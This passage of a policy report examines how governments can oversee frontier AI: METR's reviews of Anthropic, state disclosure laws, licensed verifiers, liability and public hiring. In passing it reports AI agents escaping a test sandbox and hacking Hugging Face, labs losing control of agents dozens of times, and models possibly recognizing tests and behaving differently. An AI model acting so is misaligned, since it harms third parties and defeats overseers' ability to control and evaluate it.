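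Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In the same announcement, the government promised to pass a cybersecurity bill with tougher fines and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. The bill covers essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, as well as data centers and managed IT providers. The government was ready to put legal duties on a hospital's IT supplier, but it relied on requests to the companies that make frontier models. Burnham's principles could lead to the statutory requirements that Chi Onwurah asked about in the House of Commons letter in September, but they don't create any.

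Liam Byrne, the committee member who raised the subject, doubted that the companies would go along with the principles and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from conversations with the companies, including Anthropic, and that even some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed.

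### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The evaluator was METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. Anthropic gave it access to internal material for two reviews in the autumn of 2026. The reviews show how much an outside team can learn that a government agency reading published documents would miss.

The first, published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, with safeguards and alignment training contributing less. That is much less reassuring,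 because each new model is more capable than the last.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency with 200 experts but only the public version could not have discovered this.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR concluded that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

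Byrne meant this report, although he described it as being about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. But it leaves Parliament, other researchers and governments without their own access to take METR's word for the most important part of the argument, because they can't check whether the evidence supports a lower or higher estimate.

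A legal right of access could reduce this drawback without requiring companies to publish anything. Anthropic's reason for redaction applies to competitors, but much less to a regulator bound to secrecy. The EU AI Office already has such a right for models sold in Europe.

The METR reviews are strong evidence that access matters, but they don't show that capacity is unimportant. METR's staff knew which internal records to ask for and could tell when the company's data didn't fully support its conclusions. A ministry staffed by generalists might have learned very little from the same access. METR's access also depended on Anthropic's agreement, so its position is no more secure than the British institute's was in August.

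### Whether better tests would settle anything

A related objection is that testing methods are too immature for more testers to resolve much. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. METR's October review supports this. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

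If a model breaks into a practice network, the test proves it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor scaffolding, or the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently. More testers can rule out some of these explanations by trying more setups, but they can't rule out a danger that none of their methods would reveal.

A simple model shows why this matters for hiring. Let *q* be the probability that existing methods can detect a particular danger at all, *p* the chance that one team finds a detectable danger, and *n* the number of teams working independently. The probability that at least one team finds it is

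*q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose that *q* is 50% and *p* is 20%. Ten teams would find the danger about 45% of the time. Doubling the number of teams to twenty would raise that to about 49%, a gain of less than five percentage points. If better methods raised *q* to 75%, the original ten teams would find it about 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real teams learn from one another, but adding teams cannot raise the chance of finding the danger above *q*.

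If the science of testing is immature, that is a weaker argument against building government capacity than it looks, because someone has to develop better methods. Governments would need more people who can improve the science and fewer who only run existing tests. The British institute employs researchers as well as testers and has put more than £15 million into grants. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software.

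Imperfect tests are also good enough to find specific flaws. If a tester gets past a model's safeguards, the company can fix that weakness even though nobody can prove that no others remain. But immature methods aren't enough to certify that a model is safe. This is a problem for supporters of stronger powers too, because an agency that had to approve every model before release would base binding decisions on the same tests.

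### Influence without powers

People who put capacity first have a good answer to the American story. According to Transformer, some company documents list weaknesses found by the British institute, but the same documents list none found by the US center. Neither agency has legal power over companies, so legal power cannot explain the difference.

The British institute's reputation also gives it influence at home. It contributes to other regulators' work and is a partner of the National Cyber Security Centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and has recruited leading technical people despite paying less than companies do. On this account, companies share models because the tests are useful to them, and ministers listen because the institute is usually well informed.

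The capacity side also argues that an office without staff won't use its powers. The EU AI Office has used its powers, sending its first formal requests within weeks of getting them. But its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, so the office may receive more material than it can examine properly.

If capacity is the main limit, the US center should gain influence as it hires, even without a new statute, and the AI Office's evaluations should stay few or shallow until its unit grows. If powers and backing matter more, officials would leave even a much larger US center out of decisions like the export controls, while requiring them to consult it would help immediately, even with its current staff. In Britain, the September dispute already favors the view that powers and backing matter more, at least on access, because the institute's access had changed since August without any change in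 its skills.

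## The case for moving the work to companies and private verifiers

A third group of researchers and legislators doubts that governments will ever match the companies' expertise, however many testers they hire. They want the law to require companies to produce evidence about their own models, and most of their proposals would have private specialists check it. Officials would set the companies' duties, read the submissions and punish failures to comply.

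This would need fewer government experts than testing every model in a public laboratory. How many fewer depends on the mechanism.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

Disclosure laws require the least from the state. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

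These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they measure catastrophic risks, what they will do when a model crosses a danger threshold, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A system card with the same information is enough, so companies that already publish such cards have little extra to do.

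The companies do all the technical work under these laws, so no official has to run a test. But a New York developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, so an official has to compare what the company promised with what it did. Each large developer will also send New York a summary every three months of the risks from models it uses internally. If six companies qualified, the state would receive 24 summaries a year, plus six frameworks and perhaps a dozen release reports. Five to ten people who understand model testing could probably read them all carefully.

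What governments can learn from incident reports depends on how the law defines an incident. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

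New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it doesn't apply to events outside the law's definition. Most of New York's categories also require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack fits it.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. A duty to monitor internal tests might have shortened that delay, but better definitions would not have.

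### New York's choice of agency

New York put its new AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department now has direct authority over large AI developers outside finance too. DIGIT registers large developers, receives their reports and can write further rules.

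A financial regulator has some experience that suits it to overseeing AI developers. The department already handles companies' confidential filings and charges the firms it supervises for the cost of supervising them. The RAISE Act likewise requires large frontier developers to pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, adds that states could exchange confidential AI reports over a platform that financial regulators already have.

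The office still has to hire staff. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire on September 21, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. That experience is good preparation for checking whether companies have filed the right documents, but DIGIT will also need someone who can judge the quality of a risk assessment.

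DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring. James can sue developers that break the law for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT's fines are much smaller, at $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information.

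New York is also building some testing capacity of its own. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reported that the state launched a center at Binghamton University in November to test powerful AI systems. Other states may struggle to do as much. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey of state technology officials in which 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly manage their own governments' use of AI, which is probably easier to staff than oversight of frontier developers.

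### Licensed verifiers

A company can obey a disclosure law while following a weak framework. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are meant to address this. They are private bodies, licensed or recognized by government, that check an AI developer's safety practices.

The most detailed American plan for private verifiers is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the draft, the US testing center would license the verifiers, and every large developer would have to hire one and give it access to the company materials it needs. The verifier would check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It would report to the center and could refer violations to the attorney general, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.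 IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that audits would take place twice a year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect January 1, 2027 | discussion draft |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | the US testing center, and state attorneys general who ask |
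| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Compulsory outside audit | no | no | yes |

Trahan's office argues in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can set their own salaries and hire without civil service rules. But the draft also plans for a substantial agency to supervise them. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, let it charge fees to verifiers and large developers, and let it pay technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. The $100 million would cover the center's own tests as well as licensing.

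A rough calculation suggests how many specialists the audits would need. Six large developers with two audits a year would produce 12 audits. If each took ten specialists two months, the total would be

12 × 10 × 2 = 240 person-months,

or 20 people working full time for a year. If the center repeated a quarter of that work to check its quality, it would need about five specialists for the task, and more to set standards and examine license applications. The numbers are guesses, but they show that the saving comes from checking a sample. If officials had to repeat every audit, delegation would save the government nothing.

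The draft would let the center revoke a license if a verifier lost its independence, broke the rules or used obsolete methods. The center's staff would have to know current methods to recognize obsolete ones. Transformer points out that developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers also would not need government approval before release.

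The draft has little chance of passing in its current form. It would block, for three years, state laws that specifically target AI model development, which went too far for most Democrats. Some conservatives also dislike the idea. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By November 18, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill, although they have tried to pass parts of it separately.

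California has adopted a more modest system. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for recognizing verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The state has until January 1, 2029 to set up the register, and until then auditors don't have to be on it to carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, so a developer can decline to use a verifier. Private verifiers may be agile, but they still have to wait for the state to decide who qualifies. Later in September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the system.

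Britain could build a similar market with different public bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for assurance firms, which check AI systems for customers, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. The institute's testing software would also save new firms the cost of building their own. But the institute would need a wider mandate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. Delegation would relieve them only if other people did the certifying.

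### Regulatory markets

In the American draft, the developer writes a framework and a verifier judges it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies more freedom. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The regulators would devise their own rules, tests and monitoring tools, and compete for customers by making oversight cheaper or less disruptive.

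A company would prefer the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to guard against this by checking whether each regulator's customers achieve the required outcome, and by suspending or revoking the licenses of regulators that fall short. Officials would need to measure results and be willing to close a private regulator that several large companies depend on, but they would not need to know the best way to test a model.

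This could work well for self-driving cars. A government could set a maximum number of accidents per million miles and compare the private regulators' records within months. Judging regulators by whether they prevent catastrophes is much harder, because one can have a perfect record through luck. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/*n* per trial. Suppose private regulators oversaw six companies for five years without a catastrophe. Those 30 company-years would rule out only an annual risk above roughly 10% per company, so the risk could still be 9%, which nobody would accept.

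Officials would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods as well as their results, at least for the worst dangers. They could measure substitutes for results, such as how often outside specialists get past a model's safeguards, but choosing good substitutes takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. A government might need only a few dozen strong specialists instead of hundreds, but it probably could not manage without any.

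### Liability and insurance

Liability would require the fewest AI experts in government before anything goes wrong. Developers would have to pay for the harm they cause, and they would decide which precautions are worth taking. Courts would consider the technical questions only when somebody sues, with help from expert witnesses that each side hires.

It works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *D* the damage and *W* the most the company could pay. The company's expected bill is then

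*p* × min(*D*, *W*).

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company would expect to pay only $1 billion. The company would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk, although society would gain from it.

Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, though the state would have to set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay. Insurers also have reason to inspect what they cover. In the nineteenth century, boiler insurers sent engineers to examine customers' boilers, which exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. But insurers have no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, so they may charge a price that is mostly guesswork, exclude the worst risks or refuse cover.

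The Great American AI Act would keep ordinary product liability claims against developers but protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. One large judgment could bankrupt an auditing firm, so few firms might enter the market without this protection. But a verifier that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing its license matters more. That makes the testing center's ability to notice a bad audit more important.

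### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He used the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and did not need a special AI statute. The suit is an example of enforcement after harm, because the investigation began after the attack, which Bonta now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

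The complaint, on which the court has not yet ruled, alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company withheld details of those incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

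California's case supports delegation in one respect. The state could use general laws to act on an event that its AI disclosure law did not cover, and a legal team needs technical experts only for the cases it brings. Other states were also looking into the attack, and fifteen joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

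California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment could take years. OpenAI will have released and replaced several models by then. Attorney General Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Courts can count violations in different ways, but if this one counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an order could do far more than the fines, but somebody would have to tell the judge what safe testing requires and check that OpenAI complied.

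### Relying on the companies alone

Some opponents of regulation think even these mechanisms go too far and voluntary commitments are enough. Companies already publish system cards, give the British institute early access and sometimes invite outside reviewers such as METR. Companies can change a voluntary practice as soon as a better test appears, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. When California adopted its audit laws, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

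The critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Compliance costs can have that effect. If rules cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on compliance, and a company with $10 billion spends 0.05%. A larger agency can write more rules, and the biggest companies can best afford to hire lawyers and former officials to influence those rules.

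OpenAI supported both of California's audit laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Its support is consistent with regulatory capture, but OpenAI may also want its competitors to take the same precautions it does. The $500 million threshold weakens the capture argument somewhat, because smaller developers are exempt from the heaviest duties.

The record of voluntary commitments is mixed. KQED reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Others may have had escapes they did not disclose. KQED also cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.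 Under New York's law, a company could still rewrite its framework, but it would have to publish the change and follow the new version.

Companies can also capture private verifiers. A verifier with two or three customers may depend on them more than a government agency depends on the companies it oversees.

### Who pays the verifier

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can drop one that is too strict. The auditor knows this and may go easy on its customer without anyone asking it to.

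The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral body between AI developers and their auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The federation compares this with the auditing of public companies' accounts, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

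There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. In the treatment group, auditors inspected randomly assigned plants, were paid from a central pool and knew that other technicians might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

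The experiment supports random assignment and central payment, but it also depended on repeat measurements. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. To repeat an AI audit, somebody needs access to the same version of the model, enough computing power, and the skill to judge whether the model passed because it is safe or because the test was weak. The clearinghouse would need its own people with that skill or would have to borrow them from the testing center.

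The clearinghouse's fees are also voluntary, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out. That would leave the clearinghouse checking the companies that least needed an audit. Congress could fix this by combining neutral assignment with the compulsory audits in the Great American AI Act.

### The same scarce experts

Another objection is that private verifiers would recruit from the same small group of people as the companies and the government. The work in the earlier example would still need 20 full-time specialists, whoever employed them. A good verifier might even hire them away from the agency that licenses it, leaving the agency less able to judge the verifier's work.

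Supporters can reply that a verifier can offer higher pay and hire in weeks, so it may attract people who would never join a government. It can also use the same team and software for several customers and sell in more than one country. If verification became a profession with steady work, more people would train for it. These points are reasonable over the next decade, but in the next year or two the number of people who can test a frontier model well is close to fixed, so adding verifiers would mostly move existing experts from one employer to another.

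### What happened when the FAA delegated to Boeing

The hardest objection to answer is that an agency too weak to do the work may also be unable to judge the people it delegates to. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this problem with Boeing. The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but for decades it has let private engineers do much of the checking. Since 2009, Boeing has run its own certification unit, in which Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf. In the years around the 737 MAX's certification, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a unit of about 1,500 people. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

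The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the function much more powerful during development. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked.

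A shortage of staff was only part of the cause. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Investigators for the House transportation committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. More engineers would have given the FAA a better chance of noticing the change to MCAS, but they would also have needed honest information and managers who backed them.

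AI verifiers would have one advantage over Boeing's unit, because they would not be employees of the company they checked. But the FAA was otherwise better placed than the US testing center. It could refuse to approve an aircraft, it had decades of accident investigations to learn from, and aircraft designs change much more slowly than AI models. If the FAA could lose track of one important function, a center with fewer than 100 people could easily miss a flaw in a verifier's methods.

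Delegation had also worked well for a long time, and American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the MAX crashes. In 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's certification unit. The FAA must also now review the safety assumptions behind critical new design features before it can delegate certain decisions about them. An AI agency could divide the work the same way, with verifiers repeating established tests and government specialists examining new capabilities and new kinds of failure, but it would still have to employ people who could recognize them.

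## Can governments hire the experts they need?

Britain, the United States and the EU have all tried to recruit people who can test frontier models, under very different rules. Their results help to test the three views. If capacity is the main problem, faster hiring and better pay should bring experts in. People who would rather rely on private verifiers doubt this, because they think AI companies pay too much for any civil service reform to close the gap. Those who think legal power and political backing matter most would expect good researchers to avoid an agency that ministers and companies can ignore, however well it pays.

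A recruit goes through similar steps in each place.

| Step | UK AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the post | open competition, or an exception under rules set by the recruitment regulator | open competition, direct hire or "excepted service" | call for applications under EU staff rules |
| Who can apply | almost any nationality for most technical posts | mostly US citizens | EU citizens |
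| Choosing someone | one or two skills tests and two to four interviews; no published duration | about 100 days for an ordinary federal post | several months |
| Security checks | basic check for everyone, higher levels for some posts | two to six months or more if the post needs a clearance | no published duration |
| Salary | £65,000 to £145,000 | up to $195,200 on the standard scale (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000 (2025) |

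The American figure of 100 days is typical of ordinary federal jobs of all kinds, so hiring an AI specialist may take more or less time.

### Open competition in Britain

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires British government departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. This helps to stop ministers from giving public jobs to their friends. In practice, a department advertises the post, assesses the applicants against the same criteria and appoints the best one, so a manager who already knows an excellent researcher can't simply make an offer.

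Section 12 of the Act allows exceptions. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, a guide from the body that regulates civil service recruitment, lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can make most temporary appointments by exception themselves, and the Commission audits them. But they need the Commission's advance consent for any exception at director level or above, or with a salary at or above the directors' minimum of roughly £100,000. An AI engineer who manages nobody can earn that much, so hiring one by exception may require the same consent as hiring a director.

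In 2024 the AI Security Institute asked the Civil Service Commission for help hiring people whom companies were recruiting heavily and who were used to a much faster process. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that for these people "application to onboarding is normally carried out in one week". This is probably closer to the fastest case than the usual one, because an experienced researcher normally has to give notice. But even if companies took a month, a department could easily lose a candidate while it waited for consent.

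The Commission and the institute then piloted "class approvals", in which the Commission agrees in advance to a type of role and a way of choosing people for it. The institute can then appoint a small number of people within those limits, instead of making a case for each appointment and waiting for an answer, which is the normal process for a department that needs consent. The institute still has to hold technical and behavioral interviews, and the Commission monitors whether it keeps to the conditions.

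The institute improved its processes and reporting during the pilot, and the Commission responded by letting the parent department make more exceptions. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organizations. It did not say how much time the pilot saved or how many people joined through it, so the institute's growth is only indirect evidence that class approvals work.

Figures from the institute's former parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), show that it routinely made appointments by exception. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request reports 13 such appointments in July 2024 and three in August. Eleven of the 16 were in the middle grades of senior executive officer and grade 7. DSIT called the number typical and said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff for the institute.

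Exceptions also carry a political risk. They bypass a rule against favoritism, so a scandal in an unrelated department could lead to tighter rules for the institute too. After several appointments elsewhere in government drew public interest, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It found fewer than usual and was largely satisfied, but it asked for clearer justifications and better tracking. When it checked again a year later, only about half of the organizations had fully carried out its recommendations.

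Even when approval is fast, applicants still have to complete the other hiring steps. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. Every recruit also needs a criminal record check and basic security clearance.

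The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. But it has advertised senior engineering jobs in its chemical and biological team for UK nationals only, who should normally have lived in the country for the past five years. The highest level of vetting usually requires about ten years' residence. The institute therefore has the least access to foreign talent for some of the work that governments worry about most.

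### Base salary and technical allowance

The institute also gets around the civil service pay scale by paying technical staff a base salary plus a technical allowance, which comes in the same paycheck and can be spent freely. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a current advertisement for researchers, lists five levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
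| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, but nothing on the allowance. At level 7 the contribution is

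£74,605 × 0.2897 = £21,613,

which brings the package to about £166,600. If the whole £145,000 were base salary, the pension would cost the government another £20,400 a year.

The advertised totals have not risen with the civil service scale. IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer*, a copy of an earlier advertisement from the institute, lists the same totals but lower base salaries. The base at level 6, for example, has since risen by £5,835, from £68,770 to £74,605, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Staff gained a larger pension contribution, but the unchanged totals lost value to inflation.

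These salaries are low for an AI company but high for British public research. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term post in its defense and national security program at £45,505 to £51,241. It offered senior research associates £57,000 to £58,482, which is less than the minimum salary at the AI Security Institute's lowest technical level. A university researcher might therefore get a large raise by joining the AI Security Institute, but someone from Google DeepMind would probably take a large pay cut.

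### Faster routes into the US government

US agencies fill most ordinary posts through the "competitive service". They rate and rank applicants under formal rules and give military veterans preference. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* puts the usual hiring time at about 100 days. The American rules, like the British duty of open competition, are meant to prevent favoritism.

The US center can avoid much of this procedure. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, has authorized direct hiring for technical AI roles through 2028. Direct hiring lets an agency skip most of the ranking rules when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. The center could also use "Schedule A" posts in the excepted service, which don't require formal rating and ranking. Selection for such a post could take a few weeks if the agency had enough staff to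 handle it.

Getting a security clearance can take longer than selecting the recruit. Recruits who need one wait two to six months or more on average, and foreign business ties can lengthen the wait. Agencies can grant an interim clearance to let a recruit start work, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks they use this option unevenly because they overestimate the risk that the recruit will fail the final check. The US center's unclassified testing should require fewer clearances than its work with the intelligence agencies.

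American law already allows fairly fast hiring, so the center could adopt much of the British approach without a new statute. It would need managers who are willing to use the exceptions, and personnel staff who have time to process them.

### Pay above the General Schedule

Pay is harder to change. The 1% federal raise for 2026 lifted the General Schedule's ceiling from $195,200 to about $197,200. The scale has 15 grades with ten steps in each, so a new recruit may start well below the ceiling.

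America First Policy Institute describes several ways to pay more. Agencies can offer bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but there is another ceiling on total pay, which was $250,600 in 2025. An employee already at the salary ceiling could in theory receive a 50% bonus of $97,600. The limit on total pay leaves room for only

$250,600 − $195,200 = $55,400,

or about 28%. OPM can approve "critical position pay" above that limit for particular jobs. NIST can also appoint senior researchers to special scientific and technical posts, or use the excepted service. These are the special appointments that IFP recommends.

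Other agencies have more freedom over pay and hiring. Federal bank regulators can set higher pay, and the drug regulator has special hiring powers. The draft Great American AI Act would give the US center similar freedom over pay.

Company shares would make it hard for the government to hire from AI companies even if it raised salaries. Federal conflict-of-interest rules can force an employee to sell investments or stay out of decisions that affect those investments. An AI company employee may also have unvested shares, which they will own only if they stay at the company for another few years. Leaving for the government could cost that person far more than the difference in salary. The conflict-of-interest rules are much easier to relax for staff who don't work on oversight, because an official who keeps shares in a company has a conflict when testing that company's model.

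### Borrowed staff and the Tech Force

An agency that can't match company salaries can borrow people instead. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to take staff on loan from universities, federally funded research centers and nonprofits, and the two employers can share the cost. The act doesn't cover loans from companies, so the US center could borrow a researcher from a qualifying nonprofit evaluator but not from Google.

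The Pentagon has had a separate exchange program with companies since the 2017 defense authorization act, and the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend it to AI roles throughout the government. The institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. They could help an agency adopt AI, but they would not be credible overseers of the companies that employ them.

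The US center already tries to use several of these arrangements. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 recruitment page that uses the center's old name, offers federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It advertises offices in Washington and San Francisco, so a researcher who leaves an AI company may not have to move across the country.

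The Trump administration's largest attempt to recruit technologists is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. It aimed to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to MeriTalk's *OPM launches US Tech Force to recruit early career talent*. The salaries are close to the General Schedule ceiling, but more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month.

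Getting them into their jobs took much longer. Fortune (2025) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first cohort in place by the end of March 2026. In mid-April, OPM was still offering agencies the names of more than 700 candidates. By late May the government had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The program's director expected more than 100 to be at work in June, but about 60 were.

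FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that Tech Force had about 500 engineers by mid-November, half the original goal. In June, the Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding was lengthy even when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) supplied the candidates. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud software, wrote in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on administrative leave.

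The Tech Force still did respectably to hire 500 people in 11 months, given that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 in roughly a year. But the government lost more than 16,500 people from IT roles between President Trump's return to office and May 2026, so the Tech Force replaced only a small share of them.

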